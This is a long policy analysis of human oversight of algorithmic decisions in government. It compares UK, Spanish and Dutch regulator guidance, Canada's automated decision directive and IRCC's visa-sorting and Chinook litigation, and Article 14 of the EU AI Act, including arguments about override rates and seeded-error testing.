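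The ICO found that most of the employers it examined thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one case study, a manager was trained to review every candidate's score, but looked properly at those marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. It also does not count the work of the people who designed the scoring model as human involvement in the decision, since they did it long before anyone applied.

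Within one process, officers can therefore make a real decision on successful claims and only a nominal one on the rest. An average review time would hide this. If officers spend 20 minutes on each claim the software recommends approving and one minute on each it recommends refusing, the average can seem adequate even though the claimants with the most to lose get almost no attention.

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes a worker with too little time to review decisions properly. The worker must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, and would have to read about 21 pages a minute. The AEPD also asks whether the person has the power to alter the outcome, the training to evaluate it, enough independence to disagree, and the necessary information at the right moment. A prison officer who must carry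 out a parole decision based partly on a predicted risk of reoffending can't change the prediction or the decision, so the officer's role doesn't count as human intervention.

The Dutch authority's consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), has the most practical detail. It recommends that assessors be able to use information the algorithm lacks. For example, an algorithm might treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud when a person would see a misplaced comma. It might also draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the applicant's address is protected. The draft also includes questions about whether assessors could make the decision without the algorithm, and whether they can justify accepting its output as well as rejecting it. The final guidance, published in July 2025, also covers assessors' power to override the algorithm,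 manageable workloads and monitoring, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

| What to check | Evidence a department could collect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether officers can change an outcome themselves | Managers discourage disagreement |
| Time | Minutes spent on recommended refusals, separately from approvals | Officers decide faster than they could read the file |
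| Information | Which documents officers open before deciding | They open only the score or summary |
| Competence | How well officers decide claims without the software | They don't know what kinds of mistakes it makes |
| Reasons | Written reasons for a sample of claims | The reasons only restate the software's output |

Formal authority to override an algorithm can have little effect in practice. Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into groups that received different levels of help. Its advisers could correct the result but rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer saying that the ministry would check corrections and staff would have to explain themselves. According to the EDPS, some local managers also discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

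The Polish case also complicates the advice to record reasons. If officers have to justify overriding a recommendation but can accept it with one click, agreeing is easier. A department should therefore ask for reasons whether officers accept or override the recommendation, or at least for every refusal.

### Why an override rate proves little

An override rate is easy to calculate, but a very low one could result from either passive reviewers or an accurate system. For example, according to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases.

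The ambiguity is mathematical. Let e be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those errors that officers catch, and f the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly override. Then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

Many combinations of the three values give the same rate, as two hypothetical departments illustrate.

| | Accurate software, alert officers | Poor software, passive officers |
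|---|---|---|
| Claims | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 400 | 4,000 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 360 | 360 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions issued | 80 | 3,680 |
| Expected catches among 200 planted errors | 180 | 18 |

A high override rate is no more reassuring, because officers may be replacing good recommendations with bad decisions. A target for overrides would make this problem worse. Under Canada's proposed duty to record overrides, a department would get the override rate on the left of the equation but none of the values on the right.

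*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. This test is useful when there are many cases, but it can be unfair when there are few. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, an officer who decides 50 claims has about a 60% chance of never seeing a wrong one.

A department can measure d directly by planting errors, often called seeded errors. It can copy closed files, remove the claimants' identities and alter each recommendation so that it is clearly wrong on the evidence. It then puts these files, unmarked, in the ordinary queue and counts how many the officers correct. The Dutch draft's term for this is mystery shopping. Airport security does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times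 and shows screeners at once whether they found them. The department would also have to make sure that no planted decision could reach a real claimant.

Planting more files gives a more precise estimate of how often officers catch errors. If officers catch 14 out of 20, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 86%. If they catch 140 out of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. The department should also include files with correct recommendations, because an officer who rejects every recommendation would catch every planted error.

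*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that planted errors can lead to overestimates of how many natural errors people detect, and points to research on how a target's rarity affects people's ability to find it. People tend to miss rare targets more often, so a queue full of planted mistakes may make officers more alert than usual. A department can also plant only the kinds of error it has already thought of.

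A second officer could cover some of this gap by deciding a random sample of real claims without seeing the software's recommendation or the first officer's decision. Disagreements would reveal real errors that nobody had anticipated, although a senior officer would still have to work out who was right. This costs more per file, so it is better suited to a smaller sample, with planted errors used for regular checks. Neither method should be used to punish individuals. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm, and a low catch rate may only mean that their manager has given them too little time, such as six minutes for a job that takes 15.

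### What a named decider offers besides accuracy

If these tests show that a department's officers introduce at least as many mistakes as they correct, the department could still have reasons to keep the officers. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU AI Act, connects oversight with fairness in three ways. Oversight is meant to correct bias, to put a responsible person in charge of a system that can't itself be held responsible, and to bring empathy into the decision. Green's evidence mainly concerns the correction of bias.

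An officer can hear that the claimant's illness comes and goes, ask her what happens on a bad day and decide how a broad legal standard applies to her. An accuracy test may not measure the value of this, because two reasonable officers could disagree. Green himself accepts that decisions requiring ethical and contextual judgment need a human. He would have people decide without the algorithm when it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. But he thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and little discretion is needed.

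A named officer can also answer for the decision and the reasons behind it, but naming an officer doesn't guarantee this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices. According to the EDPS, many worked under targets that rewarded volume and processed the notices without properly reviewing them. Holding those employees responsible would not have held the managers who set the targets to account.

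Accountability is therefore a good reason to have a human decide, but not to accept software that the department wouldn't trust by itself. A department that keeps its officers for their discretion should give them time to use it and tell the public that this is why it keeps them. If it also claims that the officers protect claimants from the software's mistakes, it should publish how many planted errors they catch.

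## How the Canadian rule has worked in practice

Immigration is the best example of how Canadian officials use software to decide cases. The federal immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has automated parts of several application streams, published impact assessments for most of them and defended its officers' decisions in court. Its most closely studied system sorts applications for temporary resident visas, which let people visit Canada.

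### How software sorts visa applications

In January 2022, IRCC extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC 2022). Applicants must be both eligible and admissible. Eligibility depends on matters such as whether the visitor will leave when the visa runs out. Admissibility depends on whether there are grounds for keeping the person out, such as criminality or misrepresentation. The software can decide eligibility, but only in the applicant's favour.

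The software first identifies routine applications, including some from people Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). It approves the eligibility of these applicants, then an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision. It sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers, who also decide eligibility. Only an officer can refuse an application, and the software does not recommend refusals.

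Officers wrote some of the sorting rules, and the rest come from data analysis. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, drawing on IRCC's published AIA and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. The model is a decision tree, which reaches a result by working through a series of simple questions about an application. The reviewers praised its transparency but suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. The reviewers also endorsed retraining the model every three months and recommended monitoring how it changes.

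According to the AIA, officers see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis of an application. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, since officers can't defer to an analysis they can't see. It may not work completely, because an officer who receives a file with eligibility still undecided could guess that the software did not classify it as routine. Hiding the analysis also prevents officers from telling the department when it is wrong.

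The AIA puts the system at Level II. It rates the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as little or none, partly because the software only sorts applications and makes positive findings. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because IRCC justified the low rating by relying on human decisions, but the low rating means the directive doesn't require them. If IRCC later let the software refuse people, it would have to update the AIA, and the score should rise, though perhaps not to Level III.

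### Refusals for officers, some approvals for software

Under the directive, a system's impact level determines whether a human must make the final decision, so the requirement applies to all of the system's decisions or to none. At IRCC, whether a human must make the final decision depends mainly on the outcome.

| Rule or practice | Who can refuse? | Who can approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive, Level II | Software or an officer | Software or an officer |
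| Directive, Level III | An officer | An officer |
| Visitor visas from abroad | An officer | An officer, after software has approved eligibility in routine cases |
| Electronic travel authorisations and emergency travel from Ukraine | IRCC lists no automated refusals | Software in some cases, otherwise an officer |

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine models that automate part of a decision. Seven approve eligibility, or a refugee sponsor's part of the application, and leave the final decision to an officer. The other two can approve some applications outright, which a Level III rating would prohibit. IRCC has completed AIAs for all but the electronic travel authorisation model, which it developed before AIAs were required.

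Letting software approve eligibility but leaving refusals to officers saves work and gives officers more time for the people they might refuse. But the software can still affect who is refused. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants are equally well qualified, and officers refuse 20% of the people whose eligibility they assess. If the software approves the eligibility of 600 people in one group and 200 in the other, officers assess the remaining 400 and 800. They refuse 80 people in the first group and 160 in the second. Officers made every refusal and refused people in both groups at the same rate, but the second group has twice as many refusals because the software left twice as many of its members for officers to assess. A department should therefore compare the groups' results across the whole process, not only the decisions its officers make.

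IRCC's practice of reserving refusals for officers is also less secure than a rule. At Level II, the department could end it without breaching the directive's requirement for a final human decision, although other laws might prevent that.

IRCC also seems to read the directive's scope narrowly. It states that a tool needs no AIA if it neither recommends nor makes an administrative decision, and on that basis it has not assessed the tool that assigns study permit applications to officers. But officers wrote that tool's rules, and the directive can cover a system with hand-written rules if those rules draw on their writers' experience. Whether the directive applies may therefore depend on how much judgment the rules contain. IRCC says only that the rules use "file properties", which could mean anything from the applicant's country to a rough estimate of risk.

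### What applicants make of the process

Das and colleagues compared the official documents with what applicants wrote online. On 23 September 2025, they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada, the oldest from June 2021. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics. Three were specifically about visitor visas: refusals, waiting times, and when and how to apply. The researchers analysed the posts in these three topics by hand, roughly 160 posts or about 5% of the collection.

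They found that the official explanations of the system were of little use to applicants. The AIA describes audit trails, bias tests and a model that is easy to interpret, while the applicants wanted to know how much money they needed in the bank. One person described a friend who needed a visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having C$1,500 for it. The refusal letter gave insufficient assets as a reason. Other users could only guess from their own applications how much would have been enough.

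An officer would have made that refusal, so having a human decide did not give the applicant a reason he could use. This weakens the argument that a named decider makes the process accountable. An officer may be able to explain a decision to a court, but an applicant abroad who receives a standard paragraph learns very little about the reasons.

The posts also suggest that the AIA underestimates the harm that delays cause. It treats refusals as reversible, but one pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for a birth due in November, and a visa granted the following spring would not have helped. Others had job offers or weddings to plan around. Das and colleagues argue that the system speeds up applications that were already straightforward and does little for those that need more checks. Applicants also suspected that their nationality affected their chances. The AIA discusses tests for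 gender bias but, according to the researchers, does not substantially address nationality or wealth.

These posts are better evidence of what applicants understand than of what the software does. People who got a visa quickly have less reason to post, and an applicant can't tell whether a delay came from the sorting, a security check or a shortage of staff. Das and colleagues don't present the posts as representative. Still, only nine of the AIA's risk questions ask for a written explanation, so departments have little room to describe how a delay affects people.

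### What the federal AI Register leaves out

*Bureaucratic Silences*, a study of the federal AI Register by some of the same researchers, examined a much wider range of systems. The government first published the register, a list of its AI systems, in November 2025. It covers 409 systems at 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About 44% of the systems were in development and 39% were in use. About 86% were intended for government employees, and roughly a fifth used personal information.

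The register generally presents trained staff as the people who decide, but it rarely explains how they decide. One border agency tool, Fuzzy Search, compares names across databases and produces ranked matches and security flags. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry doesn't make clear whether an officer can treat a flag as advice or must send the traveller for further screening. Few entries describe how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes, and many don't mention that the system could be wrong.

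Chinook, a tool that officers use to process visa and permit applications, does not appear in the AI Register under that name. IRCC says it is not AI, which could explain the omission. But the directive also covers systems without AI, so a system could be missing from the register and still need an AIA. IRCC's list of technology includes what seems to be Chinook, described as an aid that gathers application information into one spreadsheet, with an AIA "in progress".

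The study examined the register's entries, not the offices that use the systems, so it can't establish how well staff supervise the software. An agency may train its officers thoroughly without mentioning the training in a short description. Such omissions matter mainly because outsiders have few other ways to check how the systems are supervised.

No public audit seems to have tested whether departments follow the directive's rule on final human decisions. The closest figure, cited in *Bureaucratic Silences*, comes from a Western University tracking project that found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. This is poor transparency, but it doesn't mean that the other 96% broke the rules, because the directive doesn't cover every automated tool. An audit would need to establish which of the 303 required an AIA, then check the case records of any at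 Level III to see who made the final decisions.

### How many systems reach Level III?

Nobody appears to have published a count of federal systems at each impact level. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, reported that the department had published seven AIAs by December 2023. It put the visa sorting system at Level II, along with a system for the spouses and partners of people in Canada. The employment-insurance system with published answers is also at Level II. Three systems from two departments are too few to show the distribution across the whole government, but they show that a system can handle decisions about family life, travel or income without reaching the level at which a human must make the final decision.

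If the full list looked similar, the rule would apply to few of the decisions people care about most. Officers would still decide many of them because of other laws or department policy, as IRCC's officers do now. It would then be a mistake to credit the directive with those human decisions, or to blame its Level III rule when officers decide badly.

Perhaps few systems reach Level III simply because departments mostly use software for low-stakes work. The register partly supports this explanation, since many of its systems are office tools for searching, translating and summarising. But a tool for employees can contribute to a high-stakes decision about a member of the public, such as a visa refusal that keeps someone from a birth or a wedding.

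Departments might also design their systems to stay below the impact level at which a human must make the final decision. This can be legitimate, since a department that automates only positive findings gets a lower rating and also protects applicants. It would be worse if a department kept the same software, changed a few doubtful answers in its impact assessment and removed the officers. Both cases can produce the same published level, so an outsider also needs to see how the design changed.

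The scoring could also be responsible, either because it gives limited weight to harm or because it deducts 15% for mitigation. The Secretariat could test this by publishing every system's raw score, mitigation score and final level in one table. If many systems had raw scores from 85 to 99 but ended up at Level II, the deduction would be keeping the rule from applying to them. If most scored around 50 before any deduction, researchers would have to check whether the uses are low-stakes or the questions give too little weight to harm.

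### What the Federal Court accepts as an officer's decision

Chinook has produced more litigation than the sorting system, probably because officers use it while deciding applications. IRCC developed the Excel-based tool in 2018 to handle growing numbers of applications. One part arranges applicants' information in columns, and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that an officer can adapt. Immigration lawyers complained that the resulting refusals were generic and had little connection to the evidence. IRCC maintains in *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) that the tool neither makes nor recommends decisions.

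The Federal Court, which reviews these decisions, has mostly agreed that officers make them. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a refused applicant argued that AI had made the decision. According to the law firm Fasken (2023), the court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but found that an officer had made the decision. The use of AI was therefore irrelevant, and the court had to consider only whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair. In *Raja* (2023), according to CILA, the applicant argued that relying on Chinook made a work permit refusal unreasonable. The court said the tool was not meant to assess evidence or make decisions.

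The Federal Court (2024) gave a much fuller account in *Mehrara*. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who had run a production business, wanted to study management in Canada. An officer using Chinook refused her a study permit, doubting that her plans made sense and that she would go home. Mehrara had explained in detail how the course would help her restart her business, and Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why that evidence was unconvincing. The officer also had not explained why travelling with her son weakened her ties to Iran when her husband was staying there.

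But the judge did not accept that Chinook, rather than the officer, had made the decision. He found that Mehrara's lawyers had relied on untested assumptions to estimate how little time the officer had for the file. They also argued that when an officer had used Chinook, he should drop the usual presumption that the officer considered all the evidence. The judge refused, because an applicant can rebut the presumption by identifying important evidence that the officer's reasons don't address. Mehrara won by doing this, without proving anything about the software.

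Later cases have not made it easier to challenge the officer's role. An article on Mondaq suggests that *Pjetracaj* (2025) may reflect a developing requirement for "clear evidence" before an applicant can rely on the use of Chinook. In another case, Ms. Juárez pointed out that the reasons for her refusal had the same time stamp as the note recording the officer's use of Chinook. The Federal Court held that the matching time stamps did not show how long the officer had spent on the application, or that the officer had not really made the decision.

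The court treats a decision as the officer's if an officer issued it and the applicant can't produce good evidence that someone or something else made it. The officer doesn't have to prove how long the review took or which documents were open. The European and UK data protection regulators ask for much more. The manager in the ICO's example, who glanced at low-scoring candidates before rejecting them, would probably count as a human decision-maker under the Canadian cases, though a court might still overturn the rejections if the reasons given were poor.

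The court's approach usefully tests the part of the decision that the applicant can see. An officer who overlooks half the file will often write reasons that don't fit it. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* similarly warns, based on another study permit case, that a decision may be unreasonable if software gives the officer a truncated view of the application. But ready-made reasons can make a rushed decision look considered, and only applicants who go to court have a judge examine the decision. Mehrara brought her case in 2023, won in October 2024 and then had to wait for a different officer to decide again.

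Applicants also have trouble getting evidence about the software. Every day, IRCC deletes the material that Chinook generates, including officers' working notes. Justice Battista didn't need that material in *Mehrara*, because the officer's written reasons were enough to show the error, but he doubted that daily deletion was best practice, particularly where an application carries a risk indicator. Risk indicators are warnings that can come from a tool that searches past applications for patterns linked to fraud and other problems. Mehrara's file had none, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were. An applicant whose file had one might need to know what the officer saw, but the record could be gone by the time of the hearing.

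These rulings apply the general law of judicial review, so they do not settle what the directive means by a final human decision at Level III. A department would probably cite them if someone accused its officers of signing whatever the software recommended. The Secretariat could avoid that argument by requiring departments to record what officers saw and which documents they opened when making Level III decisions.

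### Fewer staff and more AI

Officers may soon have less time for each case. Under the 2025 budget, the government planned to cut 28,000 federal positions by 2029, and departments had to find savings of up to 15% (CP24, 2026). In March 2026, the Secretariat published plans from 90 departments and agencies to meet those targets. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the November 2026 budget left the government on course to shrink the public service by 10% by 2029 and provided $1 billion over five years for technology projects intended to improve services and make public servants more productive.

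In the earlier example, officers had 15 minutes for each disability claim. If the department lost 10% of its officer hours, they would have 13.5 minutes. If claims also rose by 10%, they would have about 12. That might be manageable, but departments won't necessarily spread their cuts evenly. An office that lost a third of its officers would have 10 minutes per claim, even with no increase in claims.

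The cuts also make a Level II rating more valuable, because a department that lets software decide claims can count the officers' salaries towards its savings target. Automation could also help the officers who remain, if it handles routine work and managers let them spend the saved time on difficult cases. IRCC's sorting system could work this way, but only for as long as the department keeps those officers' positions.

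A new agency, Digital Transformation Canada, will lead much of the government's work on AI. *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) announced it on 3 September, with Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, in charge. The agency will combine Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the government's computing, with parts of three other organisations, including the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Pichette has told a parliamentary committee that it will focus on services with many transactions, according to *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly* (Morrison, 2026). Small changes in the time spent on each case affect staffing most in those services.

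It is not yet clear whether responsibility for the directive will move. The announcement refers to "selected functions" from the Secretariat but does not name the directive or the team that looks after it. *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026) interprets the change as putting digital policy and money in one place, but this is one commentator's reading. The government included legislation for the agency in its Budget Implementation Act, which had passed first reading by 30 November. For now, it is safer to assume that the Treasury Board remains responsible, since it issued the directive under its own statutory powers and the government has announced no transfer.

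If the directive moved to an agency that builds software for many departments, the agency could add intervention points, access logs and random checks to all of that software, whereas a policy team can only ask departments to add them. But the agency would also be enforcing the directive against projects it had promoted, and perhaps built, while under pressure to show savings. If the directive does move, someone outside the agency should check the impact levels of the agency's systems.

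## Reading Article 14 of the EU AI Act beside the graded rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, but it has no impact levels, and only one of its provisions specifies what people must do before anyone acts on an output. A Canadian department can look up whether an officer has to decide each claim, while a European agency has to interpret the article, which lawyers could reasonably read in at least three ways. It may imply a grading that requires human involvement before irreversible decisions take effect. It may rule out such a grading, because it requires a prior check for only one use. Or it may govern only what the software lets people do and leave other laws to determine who decides.

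### What the article requires of a system

Paragraph 1, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Testing before launch is therefore not enough by itself. But the paragraph doesn't distinguish between an officer who reads every benefits claim and a supervisor who watches a dashboard of results, since both oversee the system while it is in use.

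Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The amended Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Suppose a provider sells its software as an aid for officers who make up their own minds. An office that accepts every recommendation is then using it outside its intended purpose, and given the evidence on automation bias, the provider could hardly call this unforeseeable. There is a good argument that the provider has to design against such use and not merely warn about it.

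Paragraph 3 is the closest the article comes to grading. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, for example by keeping the refusal button locked until the officer has opened the medical reports. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having an officer with medical training decide all refusals. In both cases the provider must identify the measure before selling the system or putting it into service, when it may know little about a particular agency's backlog.

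Under the fourth paragraph, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation", and to stop the system safely. A system that managers could switch off but not overrule on a single claim would therefore not meet the requirement.

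The verbs in that list cover both people who act before the outcome and people who act afterwards. An officer can disregard a recommendation only before acting on it, whereas reversing an output makes most sense once it has had some effect. The paragraph requires that these people be able to take such steps, but only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it does not require them to take any. The provider therefore complies if an officer can override the software, even if no officer at the agency ever opens a file.

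Recital 73 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), part of the explanatory preamble, supports the same reading. Systems should, as appropriate, help the person overseeing them decide "if, when and how to intervene". Canada's directive removes that choice from the officer at its top two levels, where a human must make the final decision.

### Two people before anyone acts on a face match

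Paragraph 5 does require human confirmation before a deployer acts on a match from remote biometric identification. This means recognising people at a distance, usually without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match before the deployer takes any action or decision based on it.

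Paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires an intervention point rather than a final human decision. Two employees must confirm that the man on camera is the man in the database, but the paragraph doesn't specify who then decides whether to detain him, or on what grounds.

How much protection the second person adds depends on whether the two checks are done "separately". If each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of them. If the second checker simply follows the first, the share stays at 30%. When two people look at the same blurred image, the share will probably fall between 9% and 30%, because whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Recital 73 suggests that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically, but such a record wouldn't show whether the second person formed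 an independent view.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, and their mistakes can lead to someone being detained. The legislators applied the article's strictest oversight rule to a use with serious consequences, but let member states remove it for some of the bodies whose errors would do the most harm.

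### What the deployer has to add

Article 26 turns some of these abilities into duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The word "support" is probably the best basis in the Act for arguing that these people need enough time, since an officer may be competent and authorised to disagree but still too rushed to oversee anything.

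Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which must include the oversight measures, but they may organise their own staff and resources to carry those measures out. A provider could therefore set a binding rule on timing by stating in the instructions that an officer must decide every refusal before the letter goes out. An agency that issued refusals automatically would then breach Article 26, although the Act itself contains no such rule for benefits.

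Providers have a commercial reason not to write such an instruction. Software that needs an officer for every refusal saves less money than a rival that needs one only for appeals. An agency that develops its own system and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it writes the instructions it must then follow. Canadian departments that score their own systems raise a similar difficulty, except that the agency has no published points scale to explain.

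The 2026 amendments weakened one related duty. Article 4 of the Act now requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 did not change, so an agency that puts an untrained clerk in charge of oversight can't defend itself by citing the softer wording of Article 4.

### Systems that do not materially influence a decision

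The Act's oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses outside regulated products, including evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for a later assessment. No system that profiles people can qualify. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life, such as health, work or economic situation, so software that scores a claimant's capacity to work is always high-risk when its use is on the list.

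The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. The examples that bear on case handling are quite specific:

| Task | Can the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Converting scanned visa files to text and filing them in fixed folders | Yes |
| Flagging incomplete forms so that the applicant can correct them | Yes |
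| Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Yes |
| Comparing completed eligibility checks with past decisions for quality control | Yes, if people properly review any discrepancies |
| Labelling documents as useful or less useful | Not as a narrow procedural task |
| Producing a recommendation or evaluation for a specific case | Not as a preparatory task |

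The form-checking example may be too generous. If the software wrongly flags a form as incomplete, a claimant with no income waits longer for a decision, even though nobody has formally refused her anything. The other distinctions seem sound.

Two of the exemptions cover software that improves a result or looks for deviations, but only after a person has completed an assessment. Under the Commission's draft, that assessment must really be complete, and the reviewer must then consider the software's finding together with everything that went into the original decision. An agency that wants the exemption therefore has a reason to let officers decide first and use software to check their decisions. This order also makes officers less likely to anchor on a recommendation, so this part of the Act may influence timing more than its drafters intended.

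The exemption resembles the American principal-basis test in that both depend on how much an output contributes to a decision, but they treat human review very differently. Under the US personnel office's guidance, an agency can take a hiring tool out of the high-impact category by having officials independently justify each result from the source documents. The European Commission would not accept this, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. A provider therefore can't obtain the exemption merely by requiring a person to take part. The details of that person's role matter only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural or preparatory, or that it refines finished human work.

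A US health department tool that only extracts data from notices might be exempt under both the US and EU approaches. Software that recommends refusing a disability claim would be high-risk in Europe however carefully officers checked its recommendations. An American agency with the same officers would have a decent argument that it need not follow the minimum practices. The European approach is better here, because carefully reviewing individual files doesn't replace testing and monitoring the software.

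The Commission's draft also treats several modules as one system if together they materially influence a decision, even if each module would be exempt on its own. A provider therefore can't split the disability software into a document reader, a scorer and a letter writer and then describe the reader and the letter writer as clerical tools unconnected with the refusal.

Europe's procedure for claiming the exemption is less open than the American one, though, because US agencies have to publish a summary of their reasons. In the EU, the provider assesses its own system, documents the assessment and registers the system in an EU database. Until this year the registration had to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deleted that requirement to simplify registration. Only authorities can request the full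 assessment.

### Whether Article 14(3) contains an unwritten grading

If oversight has to match the risk, it seems natural to grade oversight within the high-risk class. A person would act before irreversible decisions take effect, and later review could be enough for reversible ones. Canada's levels are largely based on this idea, though its scoring doesn't always follow it.

The purpose stated in paragraph 2 supports this reading. An agency that relies on appeals for decisions that cause people to lose their homes would struggle to explain how its oversight prevents or minimises that loss.

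Reversibility also matters under Article 7 of the Act. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must look at how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. If legislators would not call a wrongful benefit refusal easily reversible, an agency should hesitate to put it in a lower tier just because an appeal officer can pay the arrears. This is only an analogy, because Article 7 governs additions to Annex III and not oversight, but it comes from the same statute.

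Irreversibility isn't a sufficient reason to require a human decision beforehand either. Annex III covers software that classifies emergency calls and dispatches help. Someone can die because the software assigns the wrong priority, or because help is delayed while a supervisor checks it. Requiring a person to decide first whenever the outcome is irreversible would make some of these systems more dangerous.

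A rough formula separates the two situations. Let p be the chance that the software's output is wrong and d the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. H is the part of the harm from a wrong outcome that later review could not undo, and D is the harm from waiting for the reviewer. Leaving aside staff costs and the reviewer's own mistakes, a check before the outcome does more good than harm if

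p × d × H > D.

With a 5% error rate and reviewers who catch 60% of errors, p × d is 0.03, so the irreversible harm has to be more than 33 times as bad as the delay. Losing a flat is plausibly that much worse than waiting another day for a decision. For an ambulance, the harm from delay (D) can be nearly as large as the irreversible harm (H), so the check fails the test. If reviewers catch only 10% of errors, the required ratio rises to 200. The case for having a person check first is therefore weaker when reviewers catch fewer errors, and rules graded by impact alone don't account for this.

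The phrase "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" is broad enough to include every term in the formula. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the harm from delay is part of the context. Still, nobody can measure all these terms in one unit, and a right to a fair decision is not just a quantity of harm avoided.

Paragraph 3 doesn't specify a result. A provider could respond to a high risk with a better interface, a second reviewer, a waiting period before refusals take effect or a limit on what the software may decide, and any of these might be commensurate with the risk. A final human decision is another possible measure, and probably the right one for some systems, but an authority would have to explain why the alternatives were inadequate before fining a provider for omitting it. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties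 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and courts are rightly cautious about basing penalties of that size on an unwritten rule.

The defensible reading of Article 14 is therefore narrower than a European version of Canada's levels. When a mistake could do serious damage before anyone could correct it, an appeal process is not enough, and the provider and deployer need some measure that works before the damage occurs, unless the delay would be worse.

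### What the two-person rule implies about other uses

A lawyer for an agency that automates refusals would start from paragraph 5, which prohibits acting on a remote biometric identification until people have checked it. The lawyer would argue that legislators could have extended this rule to benefits, visas and hiring, and that courts should not extend it when legislators chose not to.

Other parts of the Act strengthen this argument. Article 5 forbids decisions with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of real-time biometric identification by the police, and Article 26 contains a similar ban for police who identify people later from recordings. Article 26 also requires deployers to inform people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. That duty would make little sense if a person always had to make the decision, so lawmakers plainly expected some high-risk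 systems to decide by themselves.

This shows that Article 14 does not require a final human decision for every high-risk system, but it does not rule out that the article sometimes requires a person to act first. The two-person check in paragraph 5 applies "in addition", and the measures under paragraph 3 must ensure it, so a paragraph 3 measure can take the form of a prior check. The legislators required such a check for one use and left open whether other uses need one.

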